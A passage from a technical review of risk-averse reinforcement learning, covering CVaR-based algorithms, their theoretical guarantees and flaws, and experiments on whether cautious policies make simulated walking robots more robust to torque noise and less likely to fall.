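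Real falls happen at different moments, so their returns differ. The weights then reflect those differences, and the update trains the robot to fall later. Episodes without a fall lie outside the tail and don't affect the update.

Greenberg and colleagues proposed starting with α near 1 and lowering it gradually, so that the policy first learns from nearly all its episodes. They also sampled dangerous conditions more often, which requires control over the simulator's random parameters. Luo and colleagues object that many applications don't allow such control. Simulators for legged robots usually do, because domain randomisation depends on it.

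### Repairs that use every episode

Luo and colleagues build the policy from two parts:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of following π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w, while πⁿ learns from all the stored episodes by implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. This method estimates the value Q of each recorded action and the value V of each state, then trains πⁿ to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(c(Q − V)) for some positive c. Actions estimated to be better than usual for their state therefore have the most influence.

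Luo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze in which each step costs 1 point and the goal pays 10. The shortest route crosses a red cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30, and a longer route avoids it. An untrained policy mostly wanders without reaching either the goal or the red cell, so its worst returns are all the same and the CVaR gradient vanishes. With a good risk-neutral policy mixed in, some episodes reach the goal and the tail is no longer flat. After training, w was high only around the start, where the safe route branches off. (They computed πⁿ in advance for the maze. In larger tasks a pre-trained πⁿ often led to poor risk-averse policies, so there it learns alongside π′.)

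This repair works when the tail is flat because the policy is incompetent. It helps less when the tail is flat because every disaster carries the same penalty, since a risk-neutral walker with the fast gait still falls one time in ten. The method also relies on the cautious and risk-neutral policies choosing the same action in most states. That is plausible for a robot that must step around an occasional hole, but less so when caution means a wider stance or a slower stride, which change nearly every action.

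Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the reward and leaves the training algorithm alone. In Luo and Delage's account, it fixes the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at q*, the α-quantile of the best policy's return. Maximising CVaR then amounts to maximising E[min(R, q*)], the average return after everything above q* has been cut off. The capped return splits into a reward for each step:

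r̂ₜ = min(kₜ, q*) − min(kₜ₋₁, q*)

where kₜ is the total reward collected up to step t. These rewards add up to min(R, q*), apart from a constant if q* is negative, so a risk-neutral algorithm can learn from all of them. With a cap of 4,300, the fast gait averages 3,920 points and the cautious one 4,265, and training selects the cautious gait. Nobody knows q* before training, but in this example a rough estimate is enough, because every cap between 500 and about 4,680 gives the same choice. A cap of 5,000 leaves both gaits' returns intact and selects the fast one.

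The capped reward shows why static CVaR doesn't penalize late falls. A walker that earns 5 points a step reaches the cap of 4,300 after 860 steps, so a fall in the remaining 140 doesn't reduce its capped return. A related method by Kim and Min (2024) multiplies each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail.

Luo and Delage instead add a second term to the objective:

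ω CVaR_α(R) + (1 − ω) × average of VaR_β(R) over β between 0 and α

CVaR is itself the average of the quantiles below α, so the two terms are equal and the objective hasn't changed. The benefit lies in how the program estimates the gradient. Quantiles satisfy an equation like Bellman's, which lets a critic learn them from single transitions:

q(s, β, a) = β-quantile of { r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) }

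Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. A random quantile of a distribution is a random draw from it, so the expression in braces is one possible return.

In the simplest version of the training rule, the program computes the surprise δ = r + γv(s′, u) − v(s, β), where v is the current estimate of the quantile in each state. If δ is positive or zero, v(s, β) rises by β times the step size. Otherwise it falls by 1 − β times the step size. The estimate settles when δ is negative a fraction β of the time, which is the definition of a β-quantile. The actor learns from the same signal. At β = 0.1, an action followed by a good surprise gets a score of +0.1 and one followed by a bad surprise gets −0.9, so the policy now learns from successful steps too.

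An optimal policy for a quantile would have to keep track of the reward collected so far. Luo and Delage's policy uses only the current state, because a neural network may not reliably learn one that also tracks reward. Their method therefore only approximates the theory.

### CVaR as a constraint on the average

CPPO, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the average return as the objective and sets a floor under the bad episodes:

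maximise E[R] subject to CVaR_α(R) ≥ b

It builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used risk-neutral algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. A Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 turns the constraint into a price. Training then seeks the highest value over policies and thresholds η, and the lowest over μ, of

E[R] + μ (η − E[(η − R)⁺]/α − b)

For fixed μ and η, the policy maximises the average of an adjusted score, R − (μ/α)(η − R)⁺, which penalises episodes whose return R is below the threshold η. The threshold moves towards the α-quantile of the returns. The multiplier μ rises while CVaR is below b and falls towards zero while CVaR is above it, so a policy that easily meets the constraint trains as it would under ordinary PPO. Every episode contributes through the average return, so learning doesn't stop when the worst episodes all have the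 same return.

The designer sets the degree of caution by choosing b, the minimum acceptable CVaR, in points of return. At α = 0.1 and b = 3,000, the fast gait fails with a CVaR of 500 and the cautious gait passes with 3,950. At b = 400 both pass, and the fast gait is preferred for its higher average return. The method therefore depends on how well the designer knows the reward scale. If no policy can reach b, μ keeps growing and training approaches pure CVaR maximisation.

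Ying and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much performance a policy can lose when the dynamics change. It depends on the range of the value function V, meaning the gap between the average future return from the best state and from the worst. Suppose the change shifts at most a share ε of the probability at each step from some next states to others. A standard argument then gives

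change in average return ≤ (γε/(1 − γ)) × (highest V − lowest V)

In the worst case, the change moves probability ε from the best state to the worst at each step, and γ/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights on those steps.

The bound is too loose to be useful for motor noise. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 99ε. If the training simulator has normally distributed noise on one torque and the real noise is 50% larger, ε is about 0.19 and the bound is 19 times the range. If the simulator had no noise, ε is 1 and the bound is 99 times the range. Both bounds exceed the most a walker can lose, which is its whole return.

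CVaR is also an indirect way to reduce the range of state values. In Walker2d, a state where the robot is about to fall has a value near zero under any policy, so the range is roughly the value of the best state. A gait that earns less reward per step therefore has a smaller range even if it falls just as often. For this reason, the evidence for CPPO comes mainly from its tests in disturbed simulators.

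### An exponential critic

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, maximise the exponential criterion instead of CVaR. In the notation used earlier, with λ > 0 for risk aversion, its value function satisfies

Q(s, a) = r − (1/λ) log E[exp(−λV(s′))]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The equation is exact for undiscounted returns, and the same λ applies at every step. (With discounting, λ has to shrink by a factor γ from each step to the next.) The policy that looks best from the start therefore still looks best later on.

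A program can't estimate the logarithm of an average without bias from one sample, so earlier methods trained a critic on the exponential, which can be too small for a computer to represent. At λ = 1, for example, a return of 5,000 becomes exp(−5,000), which a computer rounds to zero. Granados and Pacheco trained such a critic to balance a pole on a cart at four settings of the risk parameter, two risk-averse and two risk-seeking, and it learned an optimal policy at only one. In the risk-averse settings, the value estimates and their gradients were almost zero.

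Their algorithm lets the network output the logarithm. Let x be this output for the current state and action, and y the target, which is −λr plus the output for the next state. The gradient of the squared error between eˣ and eʸ contains the factor

eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) = exp(x + max(x, y)) × f(x, y)

where f always lies between −1 and 1. All the danger of overflow now sits in the first exponential. The program subtracts a constant from its exponent, which only rescales the update, and clips what remains. With these changes the critic learned an optimal policy at all four settings.

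The actor follows the gradient of the risk-adjusted value, much as in SDPG but with two critics to limit overestimation. The algorithm only approximates this gradient. The exact gradient gives extra weight to states that the pessimistic adversary would make more likely, but the algorithm weights states by how often they occur in the replay pool and drops a term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that small steps along the approximate gradient improve a policy that has a separate entry for every state, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

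Stronger guarantees exist for simpler cases. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, study tasks that never end and judge a policy by its exponential cost per step. This cost has the same kind of worst-case form as the exponential criterion for episodes. They prove that their learning algorithms reach an error of ε with a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε². The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, with tables or linear functions in place of neural networks. It also assumes that every state can eventually be reached from every other, which is false for a walker if a fall ends the run.

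### Three objectives under one name

Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the whole return, while nested CVaR applies it at every step. Per-state CVaR combines elements of both. Its critic passes back the full distribution of future returns, as a risk-neutral distributional critic does, and in each state the policy picks the action whose return distribution has the highest CVaR.

Risk-averse SDPG does the last of these. Luo and colleagues report that Lim and Malik (2022) found counterexamples in which this rule reaches neither the best static policy nor the best nested one. The action that looks best for the worst tenth of outcomes from the current state may not be best for the worst tenth of all episodes, because by that point some episodes have already gone badly and others well.

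A static method has to take the past into account. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding one number to the state, the reward collected so far, is enough. Lim and Malik combined this with a distributional critic. Their policy keeps a threshold k and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall of the future return below k. After a reward r the threshold becomes (k − r)/γ, so a robot that has already earned a lot has a low threshold and can take more risk. If the best static policy exists and is unique, it is a fixed point of this procedure, but little is known about how the procedure behaves before it reaches that point.

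### A prediction of 100 for an action worth 0

Chow and colleagues, who proved the equivalence between static CVaR and a budgeted adversary, also proposed a dynamic programme to find the best policy. It adds the current risk level to the state, where other methods add the reward collected so far. The risk level is easier to divide into a grid because it lies between 0 and 1. Many later papers adopted the method, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail to find the best policy however fine the grid is.

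One of their examples has a single decision. Chance first selects state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 200. In state 1 there are three actions, and the following payoffs reproduce the published values:

- The gamble loses 600 with probability 0.25 and gains 600 with probability 0.75.
- Passing pays 0.
- The small bet loses 100 half the time and gains 200 or more otherwise.

When α = 0.5, an adversary can at most double any probability, so it can give state 1 any weight ζ from 0 to 1 and state 2 the rest. It then worsens the outcome within state 1 as far as the doubling limit still allows, so the CVaR there has risk level ζ.

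| Action in state 1 | Adversary's best ζ | True static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pass | 1 | 0 |
| Small bet | 0.5 | 50 |

The small bet is best. The worst half of its outcomes is split equally between losses of 100 and gains of 200, for an average of 50.

The dynamic programme reverses the order of play. The adversary fixes ζ first, and the programme then chooses the best action for that ζ. When ζ is below 0.5, passing is best and the total is 200(1 − ζ). When ζ is above 0.5, the gamble is best and the total is 400ζ − 100. The adversary minimises the total at ζ = 0.5, where both formulas give 100. The programme therefore predicts a CVaR of 100 and selects the gamble or passing, each of which actually has a CVaR of 0. A real policy must commit to an action before the adversary chooses ζ, so the adversary can choose 0.25 against the gamble and 1 against passing.

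In a second example from Hau and colleagues, the predicted value is 4, but no policy can achieve more than 0. They also show that the loss from choosing the wrong action grows without limit as the gamble gets larger.

Per-state CVaR also fails in the first example. In state 1, at α = 0.5, the small bet has a CVaR of −100, while the gamble and passing each have a CVaR of 0. An actor that compares actions state by state therefore never picks the small bet, and its static CVaR is 0 instead of 50.

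The error arises only when the programme chooses actions. Hau and colleagues give a new proof that the same decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that track the collected reward also avoid the error. For quantiles, a similar decomposition remains exact even when it selects the policy, and Luo and Delage's added quantile term relies on this difference.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the programme's value differs from the true static CVaR. They study finite problems and policies whose actions depend on the state and the running risk level. For any such policy, the programme's value is at least as high as the true CVaR, so whenever the two differ, the programme makes the policy look safer than it is.

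The two agree exactly when a true worst case is compatible with the policy's rule for picking actions. In the example, the programme's policy passes in state 1 if the running risk level is at most 0.5 and gambles if it is higher. The true worst case for passing doubles the probability of state 1, which would raise the risk level there from 0.5 to 1, where the policy gambles instead. The programme therefore cannot represent an adversary who doubles the probability of state 1 against a policy that passes, so its calculation leaves out the true worst case. This conflict does not arise for a policy that depends only on the state, and the programme's value for such a policy is always correct.

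Godbout and Durand also show that the method can't guarantee a single policy that is optimal for every initial risk level, which had been part of its appeal. In the same example, the best action is to pass when α starts at 0.25, to take the small bet at 0.5 and to gamble at 0.75. The running risk level on arrival in state 1 is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the running level can't choose the best action in each. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

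### Which algorithms may claim the guarantee

The robustness theorem applies to any fixed policy, whether risk-neutral or risk-averse. Static CVaR gives a lower bound on the average return, and the algorithms differ in whether they are designed to raise that bound.

| Algorithm | What it maximises | What it may claim |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient, with or without mixing, capping or quantile gradients | Static CVaR | Training aims at the highest floor |
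| CPPO | Average return, with static CVaR of at least b | A floor of b, if the final policy meets the constraint |
| Risk-averse SDPG | Per-state CVaR | No floor by design |
| Chow and colleagues' dynamic programme | A value that may exceed static CVaR | A floor only after a separate evaluation of the policy |
| Exponential actor-critic | Exponential criterion | A floor that drops by 1/λ points for each nat of change |

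The claims in the first row hold only under certain conditions. Gradient methods may stop at a local optimum, and most of these algorithms search only among policies that depend on the current state alone, although the best static policy may also need to depend on past rewards. Mixing can fail if the cautious and risk-neutral policies rarely agree, and capping can fail if the estimate of q* is poor.

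In risk-averse SDPG, an accurate critic would give the static CVaR in the starting state, because the distribution of future returns there is the distribution of the whole return. But the actor is trained to maximise a separate CVaR in every state it visits, not only the starting one.

Measuring the CVaR directly is safer than using the critic's estimate, and it works for all the algorithms. This means running the finished policy many times in the training simulator and averaging the worst tenth of the returns. The result is less precise than the mean of all the returns. For the cautious gait, 1,000 episodes give a standard error of about 11 points for the mean return and about 110 for the CVaR at α = 0.1, because both depend on the same ten or so falls and each fall counts ten times as much in the CVaR.

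None of these algorithms maximises nested CVaR, so Osogami's theorem does not apply to them. That theorem best matches a disturbance as persistent as motor noise, because its adversary gets a fresh budget at every step.

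## Do risk-averse policies hold up better under action noise in simulation?

Theory gives no lower bound on the average return of risk-averse SDPG, so the evidence for its robustness comes from experiments. Singh and colleagues trained simulated walkers, added random errors to their torques in testing, and found that risk-averse policies earned higher returns than risk-neutral ones. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the risk-averse policies also did better without noise, one of the winning settings was only slightly risk-averse, and the published results do not include the number of falls.

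### Three tasks and four noise levels

The tasks were BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each task and risk setting, Singh and colleagues trained five policies from different random seeds. Every 5,000 simulator steps, they tested the current policy over 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. The test noise was Gaussian with mean zero, at levels labelled 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and was not used in training.

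| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | Every risk-averse setting beats the neutral one at every noise level |
| HalfCheetah | Setting 0.1 is best at every noise level |
| Walker2d | Setting 0.5 is best with and without noise, and the neutral policy is the most sensitive to noise |

The evidence is two sets of plots. One shows average return during training, and the other shows the cumulative distribution of 5,000 returns, 1,000 from each seed. Singh and colleagues give no table of returns, so readers have to estimate the size of each advantage from the curves.

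The table uses their convention, in which 0 is risk-neutral, so the winning settings correspond to α = 0.9 on HalfCheetah and α = 0.5 on Walker2d. This conversion relies on the formula used to train the actor. Their written definition of CVaR, with the usual meaning of VaR, would make a setting of 0.1 average the worst tenth of returns, but it would also make 0 the most cautious setting instead of the neutral one.

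With 51 samples, α = 0.9 means the actor learns from all but the highest 6, which is very mild caution. Of the two gaits compared earlier, the fast one, which falls one time in ten, would still score higher at this level, but the cautious one would score higher at α = 0.5.

Ignoring the top six samples might help for a reason unrelated to falls. An actor tends to favour actions whose returns its critic overestimates, and these overestimates are probably concentrated among the highest samples. SDPG has a single critic, whereas Granados and Pacheco use two to limit overestimation. The HalfCheetah result may therefore come from discarding overestimated returns.

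### How strong was the noise?

Singh and colleagues write that NoiseLevel = 0.3 × a_max is the variance of the noise, where a_max is the largest action that a task allows. It equals 1 in all three tasks, so the formula always gives 0.3, which is not one of the four levels. The levels could be multiples of 0.3 or the variance itself, and "variance" could be a slip for standard deviation. The possible standard deviations, as multiples of the full torque, are:

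| Reading | Level 0.5 | Level 1.0 | Level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level is the standard deviation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| The level is the variance | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 × level is the variance | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 × level is the standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

These are very different tests. About 3 in 100 errors exceed the motor's full torque at a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with half at 1.5. Probably no gait could survive the higher noise level.

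The last reading has some support, because 0.3 is also the standard deviation of the exploration noise in training. If it is right, the noise at level 1.0 was not entirely new, since the stored experience already included the effects of torque errors of this size. This would apply equally to the risk-neutral policies, so it doesn't explain their lower scores.

The same noise can also affect two policies differently because the simulators clip torques at full strength. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a joint given a command of zero receives nearly all of it. At the maximum command, clipping removes the positive errors, so the torque has a standard deviation of only about 0.18 and is 12 per cent too weak on average. A policy that mostly switches between full forward and full reverse thus has less jitter but loses more strength than one that uses moderate torques. Risk-averse training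 may change which kind of policy is learned, and we cannot tell from a comparison of returns whether this matters.

### A lead that was there without noise

In all three tasks, the winning risk-averse settings were already ahead at noise level 0, so some of their lead under noise may carry over from there. By definition, the best possible risk-neutral policy has the highest mean return in the nominal environment. If a risk-averse policy scores higher there, either risk-neutral training did not find the best policy or the seeds were unlucky.

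Robustness depends on how much return a policy loses under noise. If one policy drops from 4,000 points to 3,000 and another from 3,500 to 2,500, the first scores higher in both conditions, but both lose 1,000 points. On Walker2d, Singh and colleagues describe the risk-neutral policy as the most sensitive to noise, which is better evidence about robustness than a ranking by score. For BipedalWalker and HalfCheetah, they report only which policies scored highest.

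The returns also combine the effects of falling and speed. A Walker2d episode with a return of 2,500 could be a run at 4 m/s that ends in a fall after 500 steps, or a steady walk at 1.5 m/s for all 1,000. A cluster of very low returns in the cumulative distributions probably consists of early falls, but the distributions can't distinguish a late fall from a slow walk. HalfCheetah has no rule for falling, so there are no falls to count.

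Five seeds are also a small sample of training runs. A thousand test episodes give a precise average for one policy, but they don't show how much another training run would differ. The 5,000 returns in each distribution come from only five policies, and the same five were tested at all four noise levels, so an advantage at every level doesn't count as four independent results. The best setting differed between tasks, so an engineer who had to choose one before seeing the results would probably have gained less.

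Finally, the only baseline was a risk-neutral policy trained without the test noise. The experiment did not test the obvious, easy alternative of adding noise to risk-neutral training.

### Heavier bodies and faulty sensors

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested CPPO, which maximises the average return subject to a floor on CVaR. They trained ten policies per task and compared them with ordinary PPO, two older risk-neutral algorithms (VPG and TRPO) and an earlier CVaR method (PG-CMDP). In these experiments the floor moved with the worst returns of the previous training round, so it was not a fixed safety requirement.

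The table gives the returns without disturbance, as the mean and standard deviation over ten policies. The last column gives the standard errors calculated from those figures.

| Task | PPO | CPPO | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 143 | 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 435 | 464 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 248 | 362 |
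| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | 61 | 15 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 419 | 285 |

CPPO has the higher mean in every task, but only the difference on Swimmer is more than twice its standard error. Swimmer is a jointed body that moves through fluid and cannot fall. On Hopper, the spread between training runs also shrinks from 886 points to 158, which would matter to an engineer who can do only one training run, even if the averages were equal.

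The spread also suggests that a comparison with five seeds can reveal only large differences. If Singh and colleagues' Walker2d policies varied as much between seeds as these PPO policies did, two settings would have to differ by about 1,400 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. SDPG may vary less between seeds than PPO, though.

Ying and colleagues then changed the robot's mass without retraining it. The default masses were 6.36 for HalfCheetah, 34.6 for Swimmer and 3.53 for both Walker2d and Hopper. These are probably the masses of the torso alone, since Walker2d has one more leg than Hopper. Returns fell as the mass moved further above or below its default. CPPO did better than the other methods, especially on Swimmer and Hopper, but it had also started with a higher average return on both.

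VPG and PG-CMDP hardly lost any return when the mass changed. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the low values of all states under these policies, which leave little difference between one state and another. On Walker2d, the two methods averaged 629 and 597 points before any change, while a robot that stood still for the whole episode would have collected about 1,000. A small loss in return is therefore poor evidence of useful robustness. PG-CMDP performed about as badly as VPG despite its CVaR objective, so such an objective is not enough by itself.

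A heavier torso needs more torque at every step, so this test resembles weakening the motors more than adding random action noise. Another test added Gaussian noise to the robot's observations, and CPPO again did best on Swimmer and Hopper. Observation noise reaches the motors only through the policy, so a policy whose commands change little when its observations change will filter out most of it. That smoothness does not protect in the same way against action noise, which is added after the policy issues its command. A third test shifted the observations in a direction chosen to do harm, and CPPO had an advantage on Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

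These experiments ask whether CPPO keeps its advantage when the body or the sensors change. They contain no test with added action noise.

### The same noise in training and testing

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, added noise to the actions in training as well as in testing. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on actions between −1 and 1, or 5 per cent of the maximum. That is at most a third of the weakest noise Singh and colleagues used, depending on how their scale is read. Lee and colleagues added the noise to give the algorithm some risk to manage in a deterministic simulator.

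The objective was the ordinary average return, and CVaR appeared only in a constraint. In four walking and swimming tasks, the average speed over the fastest 30 per cent of steps had to stay below a limit. This limit, 2.34 m/s for Walker2d and 0.74 m/s for Hopper, was half the top speed that PPO reached after 10 million steps of training. The constraint is stricter than a limit on average speed over all steps. A robot that spent half its time at 1 m/s and half at 3.5 m/s would average 2.25 m/s, which is below the Walker2d limit, but its fastest 30 per cent of steps would average 3.5 m/s.

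Lee and colleagues trained for 5 to 18 million steps and recorded speeds over 100 episodes. The algorithm's internal threshold settled at the speed that the fastest 30 per cent of steps exceeded, as it should mathematically. Evaluation returns also became steadier during training, and the robots moved more cautiously than under unconstrained PPO. But any speed limit would probably make a robot slower and its returns steadier. Isolating the effect of CVaR would require a comparison with a policy that limits average speed, which the experiment lacks. Lee and colleagues also don't report how often the robots fell, although episodes of Hopper and Walker2d end when the robot falls.

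In the navigation tasks, a simple robot had to reach goals or push objects without breaking safety rules. The cost is the number of steps on which it broke a rule.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR constraint | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

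Each figure is the mean of only ten episodes. The violations disappear, and the reward falls by 89 per cent on Button, 35 per cent on Circle and 38 per cent on Goal, but rises on Push. We can learn almost nothing about risk aversion from these results, because the allowed cost was zero. A cost that can't be negative has a mean of zero only if it is always zero, and then its CVaR is zero too. The risk-averse constraint therefore permits the same policies as an ordinary constraint on the mean. CVaR may still have made such a policy easier to find. Lee and colleagues note that none of the other PPO-based methods in the benchmark's published results reached exactly zero.

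This design shows that a policy can learn to stay within a limit under small errors it encountered in training. The experiment doesn't test whether caution also protects against unfamiliar errors.

### Raising the noise until the walker falls

A more direct measure of stability is how much noise a walker can withstand before it falls. Pankov (2022) measured this in *Configuration Path Control*, using a two-dimensional walker with two legs, knees and nearly pointed feet. Each trial began with a small disturbance that grew steadily until the walker fell, and the time of the fall showed how strong a disturbance it could withstand.

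Pankov used three kinds of disturbance. Torque noise added a fresh Gaussian error to every joint. Torque modulation multiplied each joint's torque by a random factor that stayed the same throughout the walk, as if each motor had the wrong gain. Blows were random shoves to random parts of the body.

Pankov trained ten risk-neutral controllers with a method similar to PPO. Their average returns and energy use per distance fell within a narrow range, and their gaits looked much the same, but their stability varied a great deal. His explanation is that the average return reflects only the conditions met in training, which can be very narrow. Two walkers may follow the same path equally well while only one can recover after straying from it.

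This further weakens the evidence from small numbers of seeds. If ten controllers with the same objective and similar returns can differ so much in stability, a difference between five risk-averse and five risk-neutral policies may have little to do with the objective.

Pankov also made trained walkers more robust without training them further. His method stores 10,000 states and torques from the last round of training and uses them to steer the body back towards familiar poses. The stabilised walkers withstood about four times as much torque noise and torque modulation as the originals, and blows twice as strong. Each result is an average over 100 trials. The method uses no risk measure, so a large gain in robustness to action noise does not require one.

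In this test, a slower increase in noise gives the walker more time to fall at each strength, so results are comparable only when the noise grows at the same rate. The test would also favour a robot that stood still, unless the researcher reported speed alongside the noise at which it fell. It would still suit the policies that Singh and colleagues trained, because a higher return at the start couldn't by itself make a policy withstand more noise before falling.

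### Counting failures under unfamiliar noise

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, come closest to the missing experiment, though with a different objective. They trained policies without external noise to maximize the average return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's actions are. A temperature parameter sets the size of the bonus. In testing, they added errors drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to the actions and counted how many of 100 episodes avoided failure.

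The entropy bonus can make a policy cautious because fewer actions are safe near danger. Where four actions are all safe, a policy that chooses evenly among them has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If one of the four leads to failure, a safe policy can reach only log 3, or 1.10. A large enough bonus therefore keeps the robot away from such places, provided that the penalty for failure is sufficient. Hopper normally has no penalty for falling, so Massiani and colleagues added one of 500 points.

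Policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger noise, both on Hopper and on a pendulum rewarded for leaning as far as it safely could. The pendulum stayed more upright and so earned less reward. The Hopper gaits became slower, and some training runs at high temperature produced a robot that stood still. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour, and it would rank first if policies were compared only by their number of failures, even though the robot makes no forward progress.

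Massiani and colleagues trained the policy without external noise, but the entropy bonus made it choose its actions partly at random during training. In testing, it always took the most likely action instead. The policy had therefore been trained with random deviations from its most likely actions. Raising the temperature increases both these deviations and the bonus, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

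### Recent risk-averse tests put the noise elsewhere

Singh and colleagues presented their results at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in 2020, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. Newer risk-averse algorithms have been tested on the same simulated bodies, but mostly with randomness in the reward. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), for instance, reports tests on Walker2d and Hopper with small random changes to the reward and an objective that combines the mean with CVaR at α = 0.2. These changes don't affect the motors, so a policy can learn to avoid unpredictable rewards without learning to recover from a bad torque.

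The results are mixed even under these easier conditions. When training used only recorded data, the combined objective outperformed two risk-neutral methods on Walker2d, but the paper concludes that its gains may diminish in more complex tasks. It also notes that estimates of the lowest returns are less accurate because they rely on fewer samples. Risk-averse SDPG has the same weakness.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compares several ways of penalising spread in the return, on MuJoCo tasks where one region of the track has noisy rewards. In one task, every measure except variance and semi-variance kept the robot out of that region more often than PPO did. In another, a penalty based on the gap between mean and median raised returns quickly but did not clearly lead the robot to avoid the region. Whether a nominally risk-averse algorithm behaves cautiously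 can therefore depend on the risk measure. Granados and Pacheco also define risky regions by position, on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant.

Luo and Delage left some of these MuJoCo tasks out of their experiments because it was unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like in them. The robots can move forwards and backwards, and policies could earn high returns by wandering near the starting point. Luo and Delage consider designing tasks with a meaningful risk-averse goal a research problem in itself.

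## Do risk-averse policies avoid unsafe states and fall less often?

Risk-averse policies generally avoid states that lower their worst returns, provided the training works. The evidence that they also fall less often is weaker, because few of the experiments count falls and a state can be dangerous for the robot without lowering its return much.

### What the reward makes dangerous

A risk-averse objective depends only on the return. Walker2d ends an episode when the torso leans more than 1 radian, but a walker can lean 0.9 radians and recover without losing any reward. Optimizing CVaR therefore discourages the lean only if leaning often leads to a fall.

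The two gaits compared earlier show how the choice of reward changes what CVaR favours. The fast gait returns 5,000 points, or 500 if it falls, and the cautious gait returns 4,300 points, or 800 if it falls.

| Change to the reward | CVaR favours the cautious gait |
|---|---|
| None | Below α = 0.59 |
| A fall costs another 1,000 points | Below α = 0.72 |
| The survival bonus rises from 1 to 2 points a step | Below α = 0.71 |
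| A fall costs another 3,200 points | At every α |
| A fallen robot gets up and loses only 500 points | At no α |

(The third row assumes that the fast gait falls after 100 steps and the cautious one after 186, as their returns suggest.)

With a penalty of 3,200 points, the cautious gait has the higher average return, so a large enough penalty can make risk-neutral training cautious too. In the last row, a fast run with a fall still returns 4,500 points, which is more than the cautious gait returns without one. Training would then choose the fast gait at any level of risk aversion, although that gait falls ten times as often.

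Unlike a penalty, early termination takes away the reward from the remaining steps, which is usually positive in Walker2d. But many tasks subtract a small amount of reward at every step to encourage speed. In those tasks, ending the episode early avoids further deductions, so an accident can become the best available outcome. A survival bonus corrects this by making the reward from the remaining steps positive.

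### A grid with lava

These effects appear in a small experiment with random actions. In *ACReL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to walk around a patch of lava to a goal. The agent loses 0.035 points for each step, gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for stepping into the lava. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, steps into the lava or has taken 40 steps.

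With probability 0.1, the simulator replaces the agent's move with a random one. If all four directions are equally likely, about one step in 40 along the edge ends in the lava. Walking one row further away adds two steps and lowers the score by 0.07 points, while falling into the lava results in a loss of 1 point instead of a gain of 1.

The ACReL algorithm trains the agent against a second network, which acts as the adversary in Chow and colleagues' theorem. The adversary's budget is 1/α, or 1, 25 and 100 at the three risk levels tested (α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01). Godbout and colleagues compared ACReL with IQN-CVaR, which learns the quantiles of the future return and uses them to choose actions. They also computed reference paths with Chow and colleagues' dynamic programme, which can fail to find the best policy.

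The reference paths moved further from the lava as α fell, and the paths of both learners did too. At α = 0.04, ACReL came closer to the reference path than IQN-CVaR did. At α = 1 and α = 0.01, both were slightly too cautious. When random moves were half as frequent, the reference paths for α = 0.04 and α = 0.01 were the same, so lowering α did not always add caution.

In some training runs, the agent never learned to reach the goal. The table shows how many of the ten runs in each setting produced an agent that walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out.

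| Method and training length | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The clearest failure is IQN-CVaR at α = 0.01, which got stuck in eight of ten runs. Doubling the training reduced this to three. Godbout and colleagues suggest two possible causes: IQN-CVaR is not guaranteed to converge to a risk-averse optimum, and the agent, which observes only its own position, has to find the goal by chance the first time. With ten runs per setting, the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

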